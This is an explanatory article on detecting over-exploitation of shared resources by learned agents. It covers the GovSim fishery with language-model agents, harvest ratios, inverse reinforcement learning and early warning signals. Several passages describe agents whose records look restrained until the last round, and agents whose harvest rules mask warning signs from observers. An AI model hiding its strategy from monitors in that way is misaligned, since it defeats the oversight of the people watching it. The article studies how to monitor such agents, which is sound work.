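# Detecting Over-Exploitation of Shared Resources by Learned Agents Before Collapse

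## Shared renewable resources and the agents that harvest them

A common-pool resource is a supply of something useful that many users draw on, such as a fishery, a pasture or a groundwater basin. Whatever one user takes is gone for everybody else, and keeping users out is difficult or expensive. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) calls these properties subtractability and non-excludability. Together, they distinguish common-pool resources from other goods. A loaf of bread, for example, is also gone once someone eats it, but its owner can keep others from taking it.

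Software agents now harvest shared renewable resources too, mostly in simulation. Researchers give several AI agents access to a simulated lake or energy reserve, let each take as much as it chooses, and record how long the supply lasts. Sometimes it runs out within a few rounds. Whether an observer could have predicted this from the agents' behaviour while the stock still looked healthy depends partly on how the resource grows back and partly on the kind of agent.

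### Stock, regrowth and carrying capacity

The stock is the amount of the resource present at a given moment. The carrying capacity is the largest stock the environment can hold. Between zero and that ceiling a renewable stock grows back at a speed that depends on its own size, and the usual model for this is logistic growth:

growth = rB(1 − B/K)

Here B is the stock, K the carrying capacity and r the rate at which the population would grow with unlimited room. The stock grows slowly when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is near capacity, because food and space are short. With K at 100 tons, the formula gives growth of 9r at a stock of 10 tons, 25r at 50 tons and 9r again at 90. Growth peaks at half the carrying capacity, and the harvest equal to this peak growth is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that users can take every round indefinitely.

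For someone monitoring a fishery in a given round, the sustainable harvest matters more. It is the largest total harvest that leaves the next round's stock no lower than this round's. It changes with the stock, so a catch that is easily replaced when the lake is full can ruin the fishery when the stock is half as large.

### Why users take too much, and why they often don't

The classic account of overuse is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin pictured a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He gains by adding this animal and then the next, and every other herdsman can reason the same way, so Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

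The example goes back to lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave in 1833. Hardin presented it as a story, and later work formalized it. In Li and colleagues' formulation, each of N users bears 1/N of the damage from an extra unit of harvest, so each user has less private reason for restraint as the group grows.

Hardin's account fits people who cannot talk to one another or make rules, but it fits many fishing villages and irrigation systems poorly. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had governed shared resources successfully for long periods without private ownership or state control. They tended to have clear boundaries on who could use the resource, monitoring, penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences, and cheap ways of settling disputes. Hardin later used narrower wording, writing in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*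 that an "unmanaged commons" "inevitably ends in ruin".

Monitoring deserves a closer look, since it is the part of Ostrom's list that concerns detection. Li and colleagues express its role as an inequality. Let R be what a user earns when everyone holds back, T what the user earns by over-harvesting while the others hold back, S the penalty for getting caught and p the chance of getting caught. Restraint pays when

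p × S > T − R

A community that reliably catches offenders can deter over-harvesting with light punishments. Mistaking a poor season for cheating can end cooperation, because under some strategies in repeated games, users respond to a single breach by over-harvesting forever.

### The GovSim lake

Much of the recent work on AI agents uses the same simple fishery or a close variant. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which five language-model agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. In each monthly round, every agent privately submits the tonnage it wants, the simulation carries out all the catches at once and publishes who took what, and the agents then discuss the situation in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the cap. If the stock falls below 5 tons,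 the lake has collapsed and nobody can fish it again. A full run lasts twelve months.

The agents cannot talk before the first harvest, and Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, connect this with the early collapses they saw. It also lets an observer see from the first month's catches what each agent does without an agreement.

Because the fish left after a harvest double, the sustainable harvest is half the stock. If the stock is h tons and the group takes x, the remaining h − x tons become 2(h − x), which is at least h only if x is no more than h/2. The group can therefore take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 for each of five fishers, but only 35 tons once the stock is down to 70. Regrowth is greatest when 50 tons are left in the water, half the carrying capacity, as in the logistic model.

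Hardin's arithmetic can be done here in tons. Suppose the lake is full and one fisher takes 11 tons while the other four take 10 each. Together they take 51 tons, and the remaining 49 double to 98. For the lake to refill again, the five can take only 48 tons next month, two fewer than if everyone had taken 10. If they share that cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The fisher who took the extra ton is then 0.6 tons ahead, the other four are 1.6 tons behind between them, and the group has lost one ton overall.

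The harvest ratio is the total harvest the agents ask for, divided by the sustainable harvest at the current stock. When the ratio is above 1, the group is over-exploiting the resource.

A group that wants 55 tons every month, however much the lake holds, empties it in the fourth month. It leaves 45 of the initial 100 tons, which double to 90. It then leaves 35, which double to 70, and then 15, which double to 30. In the fourth month it takes all 30. A second group wants 51 tons every month.

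| Round | Stock, group wanting 55 | Harvest ratio | Stock, group wanting 51 | Harvest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.10 | 100 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.22 | 98 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.57 | 94 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 30, then empty | 3.67 | 86 | 1.19 |
| 5 | | | 70 | 1.46 |
| 6 | | | 38, then empty | 2.68 |

The 51-ton group exceeds the sustainable harvest by one ton at the start, and the lake looks almost full for three rounds before the stock falls quickly. The decline speeds up because the doubling applies to the shortfall, the gap between the stock and 100 tons, as well as to the fish. Each round, the new shortfall is twice the sum of the old shortfall and the excess, which is the amount by which the catch exceeds 50 tons. An excess of one ton gives shortfalls of 0, 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 tons. Cutting the excess from five tons to one delays the collapse by only two rounds.

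The lead time of a warning is the number of rounds between the warning and the depletion or collapse it warns of. If an observer watches only the stock and raises the alarm once it has fallen by a tenth, the alarm comes in round 2 for the 55-ton group and round 4 for the 51-ton group. In both cases the lake is empty two rounds later, so the lead time is two rounds. An observer who watches the harvest ratio can raise the alarm in round 1, when the lake is full, because the ratio is already above 1. The lead time is then three rounds for the 55-ton group and five for the 51-ton group.

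That advantage depends on the observer knowing the regrowth rule exactly. An observer who overestimates the sustainable harvest by 2 percent would calculate a ratio of 1.00 for the 51-ton group in the first round and see nothing wrong.

### Over-exploitation, depletion and collapse

In everyday use, "overfishing" can mean over-exploitation, depletion or collapse, which are distinct in these examples. Over-exploitation is harvesting above the sustainable harvest, whether or not the stock looks low yet. Depletion is a visible fall in the stock. Collapse is a fall below the level from which the resource can recover or be used, and each study sets its own level (5 tons in GovSim).

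American fisheries law makes a similar distinction. In NOAA Fisheries' *Fishery Stock Status Updates*, a stock is subject to "overfishing" when its annual catch rate is too high and is "overfished" when its population is too small. The agency keeps a separate list for each. *Status of Stocks 2024* reports 23 stocks on the overfishing list and 42 on the overfished list at the end of 2024. The agency's test for overfishing compares the harvest rate with the rate that produces maximum sustainable yield. This test differs slightly from the harvest ratio, but it also assesses fishing separately from the state of the population.

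Prolonged overfishing often leaves a stock overfished. But disease, pollution, habitat loss and a changing climate can also shrink a population that nobody is overfishing, and a badly depleted stock may be recovering under a light harvest. A low stock is therefore weak evidence about what the harvesters are doing now. It is also easier to know whether the catch is too high than whether the stock is too low, at least in the United States, where 372 of the 522 federally managed stocks and stock groups have a known overfishing status and only 263 have a known overfished status.

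### What a learned policy is

The groups in the table follow a fixed rule, whereas real agents adjust their catch as the lake changes. The table therefore illustrates how the resource behaves, but predicting what a group of agents will do requires knowing their policies.

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. For a fishing agent, the observation might be the current stock and everyone's last catch, and the action a number of tons to catch. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning describes the field as the study of how agents learn by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that its policy earns more total reward. The learned policy is stored in the parameters of a neural network, not written out as an explicit rule. It may be random, giving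 each possible catch a probability.

What such an agent learns depends on what it is rewarded for and how much later rewards count. Training often multiplies a reward one step ahead by a discount factor between 0 and 1, a reward two steps ahead by its square, and so on. In the GovSim lake, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons next month, as long as there is room. An agent fishing alone and looking one month ahead should leave that ton whenever its discount factor is above one half. If five agents split next month's fish equally, the one that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons, so no discount factor makes leaving it worthwhile over that month. Li and colleagues note that in economists' models, even a sole owner can find it optimal to liquidate a resource when future income counts for little enough.

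A language model can have a harvesting policy even though it may never have trained on a fishery. Researchers describe the lake in a prompt, and the model replies with the amount it will catch. Piatti and colleagues treat the policy as the product of the model and the software around it, which supplies the instructions and the memory of earlier months, so the same model can have a different policy under different instructions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) kept the fishing task fixed and added text to each agent's standing instructions about how the agents regarded one another. In the paper's illustrative runs, agents with a mixture of friendly and hostile ties over-harvested in the first month, before they had any history together, while agents with only friendly ties split a sustainable catch equally. A wider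 comparison of all-friendly and all-hostile groups of three covered four models and three kinds of relationship. The friendly groups scored clearly higher on sustainability in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and relationship. Sustainable harvesting under one prompt is therefore limited evidence that the same model will harvest sustainably under another.

### Revealed and hidden strategy

An observer sees an agent's trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurred, but never its whole policy. The revealed strategy is the part of the policy that shows in the actions observed so far. The hidden strategy is the rest, which may be what the policy would do in situations that have not yet come up or a plan the agent has formed but does not state. A hidden strategy need not involve deceit. For example, an agent that has only ever fished a full lake has a hidden strategy for a half-empty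 one because nobody has seen it fish there.

Suppose three groups each take 51 tons from a full lake in round 1. The first keeps taking 51 tons a round and empties its lake in round 6. The second takes 51 percent of the stock each round, so the stock shrinks by only 2 percent a round and is still about 80 tons in round 12, which GovSim would score as full survival. The third takes 48 tons in round 2, and its lake is full again by round 3. After round 1, all three groups have identical records, with a harvest ratio of 1.02. An alarm at that point would come five rounds before the first group's collapse, but it would be a false alarm for the third group, because no depletion follows.

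Besides the harvest ratio, an observer can monitor fluctuations in the stock, which may change as it nears a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. If the agents are built on language models, the observer can also read the plans and promises they write. Each signal's usefulness depends on whether it gives warning while the stock still looks healthy, how many rounds ahead it does so, and how often it flags a group that would have corrected itself.

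## What a harvest record reveals about a policy, and what it cannot

An observer can learn little from a month's catch without comparing it with what the resource can replace, which requires a model of regrowth. With a good model, the observer can tell that a harvest is too large while the stock is still high, but not what the same agents will take once the stock falls, because that depends on their policy.

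### Judging a harvest before the stock falls

Setting the stock B to half the carrying capacity K in the logistic formula, rB(1 − B/K), gives the greatest possible regrowth, so

maximum sustainable yield = rK/4

The Gordon–Schaefer model, which Li and colleagues treat as the foundation of fisheries economics, adds a fleet. It assumes that a given amount of fishing catches a fixed fraction of whatever stock is there. If E is the fishing effort, such as the number of days boats spend at sea, and q is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort catches, then the catch is qEB. Regrowth and catch balance when

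B = K(1 − qE/r)

A fishery with a carrying capacity of 100 tons and an intrinsic growth rate r of 0.4 per year has a maximum sustainable yield of 10 tons a year. A fleet gets that yield by catching 20 percent of the stock a year, which holds the stock at 50 tons. At 10 percent the stock settles at 75 tons, at 30 percent it settles at 25, and at 40 percent or more it declines to zero. If a fleet catches 45 percent, an observer who knows r can therefore raise the alarm in the first season, while the stock is still near 100 tons.

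Comparing the catch with current regrowth alone would raise too many alarms in this model. A full stock does not grow, so any fishing reduces it at first, even if it will later settle at a safe 75 tons. This problem does not arise in the GovSim lake because the fish there double after the harvest.

A steady catch of 7.5 tons could be 10 percent of a 75-ton stock or 30 percent of a 25-ton stock, so the catch alone doesn't show whether a fishery is healthy or depleted. The observer also needs the stock, the regrowth rate, the carrying capacity and every fisher's harvest. If four fishers in a full GovSim lake take 10 tons each and a fifth takes 20 tons unobserved, the harvest ratio appears to be 0.8 when it is 1.2.

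Some of this information is often missing. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, built a simulated fishery in which each reinforcement-learning agent sees only its own past actions and rewards. They hid the stock and the other agents' harvests because commercial fishers often lack that information too.

The maximum sustainable yield is proportional to the regrowth rate r, so an error in r can lead an observer to misjudge whether a policy is sustainable. Suppose r is really 0.4 but the observer believes it is 0.5, and the fleet takes a constant 11 tons a year. The observer calculates a maximum sustainable yield of 12.5 tons and expects the stock to level off at about 67. But 11 tons is more than the stock can replace at any size, and the fishery goes from 100 tons to nothing in about 40 years. For about 18 of those years the stock is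 between 60 and 40 tons and falls by little more than a ton a year, which the observer could easily mistake for levelling off.

In the GovSim lake, the same kind of error causes damage within months. Suppose the fish multiply by 1.8 each month instead of 2. A group that takes 50 tons a month from a full lake has a harvest ratio of 1.00 by the doubling rule, but the stock falls to 90, 72 and then 39.6 tons, and the group empties the lake in the fourth month. An attentive observer would notice the mistake in month 2, because the 50 tons left in the water should have become 100, not 90. If the group had taken only 40 tons, the observer would have had no such clue, because the remaining 60 would have refilled the lake to its cap at either growth rate. A record of lighter fishing therefore gives an observer less evidence of how much more the group could safely take.

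### What a ton left in the water is worth

Whether agents are likely to exceed the sustainable harvest depends partly on how much they gain from restraint. As calculated earlier, a ton of fish left in the GovSim lake can become two tons by the next month. A sole owner could harvest both tons, but each of five equal sharers would get only 0.4 tons.

More generally, if the fish multiply by g each month and N agents share them equally, a ton left behind returns g/N tons. An agent with a discount factor of γ gains from leaving it only if

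γg/N > 1

Two agents in the doubling lake would break even before discounting, and agents in any larger group would lose.

This result depends on what the other agents do. If everyone left the extra ton alone for three months and the lake had room, it would become eight tons, and each agent's one-fifth share would be 1.6 tons. If the other four always took 10 tons each, whatever the stock, the agent that left the ton could collect both tons, just as a sole owner would. Danassis and colleagues similarly note that computing the best fishing effort in their fishery requires complete knowledge of both the stock and the other harvesters' strategies.

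An agent may also gain by taking everything at once. Suppose the lake is full and the other four agents take 10 tons each. The fifth can take 10 tons every month, or take the remaining 60 tons now and have nothing to catch later. A permanent catch of 10 tons a month has a present value of 10/(1 − γ) tons, which is at least 60 when γ is 5/6 or more. A patient agent that cares only about its own catch should therefore hold back, provided it expects the others to do so too. But fish left in the water after the last month of a run are worth nothing to this agent, so its harvest record could look like conservation for eleven months before it empties the lake in the twelfth.

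A shared resource can survive even when its users gain from extracting more. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several "greedy" populations that share a resource with one population whose incentives favour restraint when the resource is scarce. Each greedy population chooses an extraction rate, and its payoff is that rate multiplied by the level at which the resource settles. In the equilibrium where all the greedy populations choose the same rate and the resource survives, the resource level falls as the number of greedy populations grows, but under some conditions it never reaches zero. A group's incentives are therefore a reason to watch it closely, but they are not enough to predict what it will do.

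### Two policies with the same record

Suppose five agents fish a full GovSim lake. Under policy A, each agent takes a tenth of the stock. Under policy B, each takes 10 tons when the stock is at least 95 tons and 12 tons when it is lower. When the lake is full, both policies produce five catches of 10 tons and a harvest ratio of 1.00. As long as nothing disturbs the lake, the two records stay identical, however many months they cover.

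Then disease cuts the stock to 60 tons. Under policy A, the agents take 6 tons each, 30 in total, and the remaining 30 double to 60. Under policy B, they take 12 tons each, which is the entire stock. The harvest ratio rises from 1.00 to 2.00 in the same month as the collapse, so the lead time is zero.

The observer gets more warning when the shock is milder. The table shows the results under policy B, with months counted from the shock. As in GovSim, the lake collapses when the stock falls below 5 tons.

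| Stock after the shock | Total catch in month 1 | Harvest ratio in month 1 | Month of collapse | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.01 | 5 | 4 months |
| 96 | 50 | 1.04 | 3 | 2 months |
| 90 | 60 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 month |
| 60 | 60 | 2.00 | 1 | none |

Under policy A the ratio would be 1.00 in every row, and the stock would stay where the shock left it. The signal is therefore weakest when the lead time is longest, and an observer who cannot tell 1.01 from 1.00 does not get the four months of warning.

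An observer who knew a policy completely would know the agent's catch at every possible stock level. If stock is measured in whole tons from 0 to 100, there are 101 levels, and the harvest record of a lake that stays full covers only one of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an observed trajectory as a partial policy that covers only the states the agent visited.

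More data of the same kind does not show how an agent would act in situations it never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for one common family of methods, the error in imitating an agent shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs, which is fast by statistical standards. But the error is averaged over the runs the agent itself produces. If the agent never fishes a half-empty lake, a mistake about what it would do there does not add to the measured error.

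Agents that behave irregularly are easier to study. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent sometimes tries every action, and those actions can lead from any state to any other, a long enough record will show how it behaves in every state. We can therefore learn more about fishers from the harvest record of a lake whose stock varies between 70 and 100 tons than from that of a lake that refills every month.

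If a resource is plentiful enough, its survival is no evidence that agents are harvesting with restraint. In Danassis and colleagues' model, a stock above a certain size survives even if every agent always fishes as hard as it can. They call this threshold the limit of sustainable harvesting.

### Inferring the goal behind the harvest

An observer who knew what the agents were trying to achieve might be able to predict what they would do at 60 tons without seeing them do it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal by looking for a reward that explains the agents' observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy.

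Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy, assuming that the agent acts optimally. A reward fits if, for every alternative action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for being in each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition requires that, from every state, the action the policy chooses leads on average to states worth at least as much as those action a would lead to.

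Many rewards pass this test, including one that is zero everywhere, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. They also favoured small rewards concentrated in a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These are reasonable tie-breakers, but they may not pick out the agent's real reward.

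Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an agent does. The ambiguity is a problem when several reward functions fit the behaviour seen so far but predict different behaviour later.

An agent that takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, for example, might be trying to maximize the group's long-run catch or to meet a fixed need of 10 tons a month. If the stock fell to 60 tons, five patient agents with the first goal would take 2 tons each, leaving 50 to refill the lake. Five agents with the second goal would take a total of 50 tons, leaving 10, and would catch all the remaining fish the following month.

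Observing the whole policy would settle what the agents do at 60 tons, but it would still not settle why. Cao and colleagues proved this for agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Pick any policy π and assign any value v(s) to each state s. Then the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

produces exactly that policy. In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, λ controls how random the agent's choices are, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states.

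In a lake with 101 stock levels and 21 possible catches, from 0 to 20 tons, a reward function consists of 2,121 numbers. A complete policy fixes 2,020 of them and leaves 101 free, one for each stock level. These remain free because the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of the stock level it leads to, and behaviour reflects only the total. For example, an agent that leaves fish in the water may be rewarded for having a full lake today or for catching the fish later.

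The difference matters once conditions change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities always works as a reward and fits the data perfectly. Under this reward, the agent likes doing whatever it does. It would keep harvesting as before even if the fish began to breed half as fast, whereas an agent that wanted a large catch over many years would adjust. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained to imitate expert movement then failed completely, but a method designed to separate the reward from the environment let the robot learn to crawl.

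### When the agent may not be rational

All of these results assume that the agent pursues its goal well, or at least with predictable errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described an agent by a reward and a planner, which is the possibly flawed procedure that turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward and the planner from it.

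No amount of observation is enough to do that, because for any policy and any reward there is some planner that connects them. Three simple pairings always fit:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for every other, with a planner that greedily picks the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the lowest.

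Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pairing, and by that measure the three pairings above are about as simple as any can be. A realistic account of a human's goals and biases is more complicated, and reversing both its reward and its planner gives an account of similar complexity with exactly opposite goals. A competent conservationist behaves exactly like someone who wants to ruin the lake but always chooses the action that serves that goal worst. Telling them apart requires an assumption about what the agent values or how it reasons, which observation cannot supply.

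This is a serious obstacle to learning what people want, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's concern, but it matters less to someone guarding a fishery. Their observer knows the complete policy from the start, and all of their competing explanations imply the same action in every state. An observer with the complete policy could predict the harvest at 60 tons without considering the motive. But their result weakens the case for using an inferred goal to predict the unobserved part of a policy, since the prediction will be only as good as the assumption about rationality.

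### What different conditions can add

If the observer assumes that the agents act optimally, or nearly so, watching them under different conditions narrows the range of possible goals. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a few to recover the reward, apart from harmless changes of scale. Cao and colleagues found that observing two agents can be enough if they share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in how their actions change the environment. The two policies then usually determine the reward up to a constant. In a fishery, this could mean watching the same kind of agent in one lake where the fish double each month and another where they triple.

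Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that researchers can run before collecting any behaviour. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments into one matrix, and its rank (the number of independent equations it contains) shows whether the reward is recoverable. They also found that if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, the reward cannot be recovered from any number of agents or environments. This would apply to many real fisheries. However, they showed that observers can sometimes predict the best behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward.

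The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where a reward learned in one also works in the other, but not the reverse. Shared resources complicate this further because each agent responds to the others. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026), more than one reward can fit the observed equilibrium play, so the method returns the whole set that fits.

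Wrong assumptions about patience can also go unnoticed. In a small test problem, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried many combinations of discount factors for two observed expert policies. Every combination had a reward that reproduced both policies, and about 40 percent of those rewards performed badly on new tasks. The same ambiguity exists in the GovSim lake. An agent that takes 10 tons when it could take 60 may care only about its own catch and have a discount factor above 5/6, or it may have no patience and dislike seeing the lake run low. Any estimate of impatience from harvests, including one from requests in a simulated energy reserve, depends on the reward the researchers assume.

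An observer can tell policies A and B apart without knowing the agents' goals by watching one month that starts at a lower stock of 94 tons. The five agents take 47 tons under policy A and 60 under policy B, for harvest ratios of 1.00 and 1.28. At 96 tons the catches would be 48 and 50, a difference that ordinary variation could hide. The observer can wait for the stock to fall naturally or, as in stress tests, lower it deliberately. Lowering it is safer in a copy of the simulation, because under policy B a cut to 94 tons would lead to collapse in the third month.

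A good result applies only to the stock levels tested. Agents that took a tenth of the stock when it was at 50 tons or more, but 12 tons each when it was lower, would pass at both 94 and 60 tons. The observer would have to start a lake below 50 tons to detect the change in behavior.

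## Statistical warning signs of collapse in theory

An observer who cannot deliberately lower the stock can still watch how it recovers when weather, disease or chance lowers it. A lightly fished stock soon returns to its usual level after a small disturbance, but one close to a tipping point may take many years. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) defines critical slowing down as this increasingly slow response to disturbances as conditions change. In principle, it can warn of a collapse even when the observer has no model of regrowth.

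### Why recovery slows near the limit

Suppose a fleet takes a constant H tons a year from a stock with logistic growth. The stock then changes at the rate

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − H

Regrowth and catch balance at two stock levels:

B = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK)))

The upper level is stable. If the stock dips a little below it, regrowth exceeds the catch and the stock climbs back. The lower level is a tipping point, because below it regrowth cannot keep up with the catch and the stock falls to zero. As H rises, the two levels move towards each other and meet at K/2 when H reaches the maximum sustainable yield, rK/4. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node or fold bifurcation. With any larger catch, the stock has no level at which it can settle.

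The speed of recovery depends on how much regrowth changes when the stock moves slightly away from the stable level. The slope of the logistic growth curve is r(1 − 2B/K), and at the upper level this equals −λ, where

λ = r√(1 − 4H/(rK))

A small disturbance therefore shrinks at the rate λ, which falls to zero as H reaches the maximum sustainable yield. The expression under the square root is the fraction of that yield left unharvested. When the fleet takes 75 percent of the yield, the stock recovers half as fast as an unfished one, and when it takes 99 percent, a tenth as fast, so much of the slowing happens close to the maximum. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) gives the same square-root relationship for saddle-node bifurcations in general.

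With r at 0.5 per year and K at 100 tons, the maximum sustainable yield is 12.5 tons a year. If the fleet takes 6.25 tons a year, the stock settles at 85 tons, λ is 0.354, and 0.17 tons of a one-ton dip remain after five years. If the fleet takes 12 tons, the stock settles at 60 tons, λ is 0.10, and 0.61 tons of the dip remain after five years. The larger catch also raises the tipping point from 15 tons to 40.

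### Autocorrelation and variance

An observer rarely sees a single dip in isolation, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) describe such a stable system with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks of strength σ disturb the stock while it tends back toward its usual level at rate λ.

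Over one year, a deviation of x tons shrinks to e^(−λ)x, and the year's new shocks are added to what is left. The correlation between one year's reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λ)

It rises towards 1 as λ falls to zero, because each reading increasingly resembles the one before it.

The variance also rises. Shocks add σ² to it each year, while recovery removes it at the rate 2λ, since a squared deviation shrinks twice as fast as the deviation itself. The two effects balance when

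variance = σ²/(2λ)

Halving the recovery rate therefore doubles the variance, even if the shocks stay the same size. The table applies both formulas to the same fishery.

| Catch (tons a year) | Stable stock (tons) | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 85 | 0.354 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 72 | 0.224 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 60 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 3.5 |
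| 12.4 | 54 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 7.9 |

In every row the catch equals the regrowth, so the harvest ratio is 1.00 and cannot distinguish a safe fishery from one close to collapse, but the fluctuations can. The stock also falls by nearly 30 percent between the first row and the third, so an observer who remembers the earlier level already has a reason to worry. If the fleet takes 13 tons, the stock has no stable level to return to and the formulas no longer apply, so critical slowing down is a sign that a fishery is approaching its limit, not that it has passed it.

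The GovSim lake does not show even this sign. Suppose its stock dips from the cap of 100 tons to 99. If the group takes 40 tons every month, the remaining 59 double and refill the lake to the cap. If the group takes 49, the remaining 50 also refill it. Recovery takes one month in both cases, but with the smaller harvest the lake can recover from any dip that leaves more than 80 tons, while with the larger one it needs more than 98. Because the cap limits regrowth in both cases, small fluctuations don't reveal the difference in safety.

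### How the harvesters' rule changes the signal

Few learned agents take a fixed catch whatever the stock. If they adjust, their adjustment becomes part of the recovery:

λ = (fall in catch per ton of stock lost) + (rise in regrowth per ton of stock lost)

At 60 tons in the example fishery, each ton lost raises regrowth by 0.1 tons a year. A fleet with a fixed catch of 12 tons doesn't respond to the loss, so λ is 0.10. A fleet that takes 20 percent of the stock also catches 12 tons, but it cuts its catch by 0.2 tons for each ton lost. This raises λ to 0.30, lowers the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.74, and cuts the variance to a third. If the agents compete for a shrinking stock and take an extra 0.05 tons for each ton lost, λ is 0.05 and the variance is twice as large as with the fixed catch. If they take an extra 0.1 tons, λ reaches zero, so the fishery can tip even though its catch is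 below the maximum sustainable yield.

Agents can therefore hide a warning sign. Suppose a fleet raises its catch from 6.25 to 12 tons but also learns to cut it by about a quarter of a ton for each ton the stock declines. The recovery rate stays at 0.354 and the autocorrelation at 0.70. These unchanged values are reassuring only if the agents would keep cutting their catch after a large decline, and small fluctuations do not show whether they would.

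A change in how agents harvest can also produce these warning signs when no collapse is near. For example, if a fleet that takes 6.25 tons on average stops cutting its catch by half a ton for every ton the stock loses, the autocorrelation rises from 0.43 to 0.70 and the variance more than doubles. The fishery has become less resilient, but the fleet is still taking only half the maximum sustainable yield.

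The harvest rule also determines what kind of decline follows the slowing. If a fleet always takes 40 percent of the example stock, the stock settles at 20 tons with a recovery rate of 0.10, the same as for the fixed catch of 12 tons. But here heavier fishing would shrink the stock smoothly towards zero. Boettiger and colleagues class such transitions as non-catastrophic and probably visible directly. Sau, Bhattacharya and Saha (2021), in *Recognizing and prevention of probable regime shift*, found that a stock with logistic-type growth can acquire a second stable state when the harvest levels off at high stock, but not when it is proportional to the stock.

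*Impact of different destocking strategies on the resilience of dry rangelands* uses a grazing model to compare two rules for reducing a herd. After a shock that halved the vegetation, the rangeland recovered under both rules. After a shock that left only a third of the vegetation, it recovered only under the rule that removed animals faster when vegetation was scarce. Both rules lead to the same long-run amounts of vegetation and livestock, so an observer could not have predicted this difference from those amounts.

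### Warnings from the harvesters themselves

Ecologists have studied the same problem in models of people who respond to the resource they use. In a 2016 model by Bauch and colleagues, which used data from old-growth forests in Oregon, people support conservation more strongly as forest becomes scarce. In *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*, Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024) report that the warning signals in that model's forest data were weaker than in a version without the human response. They suggest that people's efforts to protect a scarce resource damp its fluctuations, as in the fishery whose agents cut their catch.

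Even a clear signal in the forest model is hard to interpret, because it can precede either a shift to widespread conservation or the collapse of both the forest and the support for protecting it. People also protect the forest less when it seems safe and more when it is in danger, which can keep it close to the threshold indefinitely. An observer might then find that the forest recovers slowly in every period, with no rising trend to warn of collapse.

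The harvesters' own records may be more useful. Richter and Dakos (2015), in *Profit fluctuations signal eroding resilience of natural resources*, modelled a community in which each person is tempted to over-exploit a shared resource while a norm of restraint spreads through personal contacts. A collapse could start with the resource or with the community. Their 2012 conference talk on such a model, *Using Economic Information to Anticipate Collapses in Social-Ecological Systems*, listed causes including falls in the carrying capacity or growth rate, more harvesters, and more efficient equipment. Fluctuations in profits could warn of the collapse without measurements of the stock.

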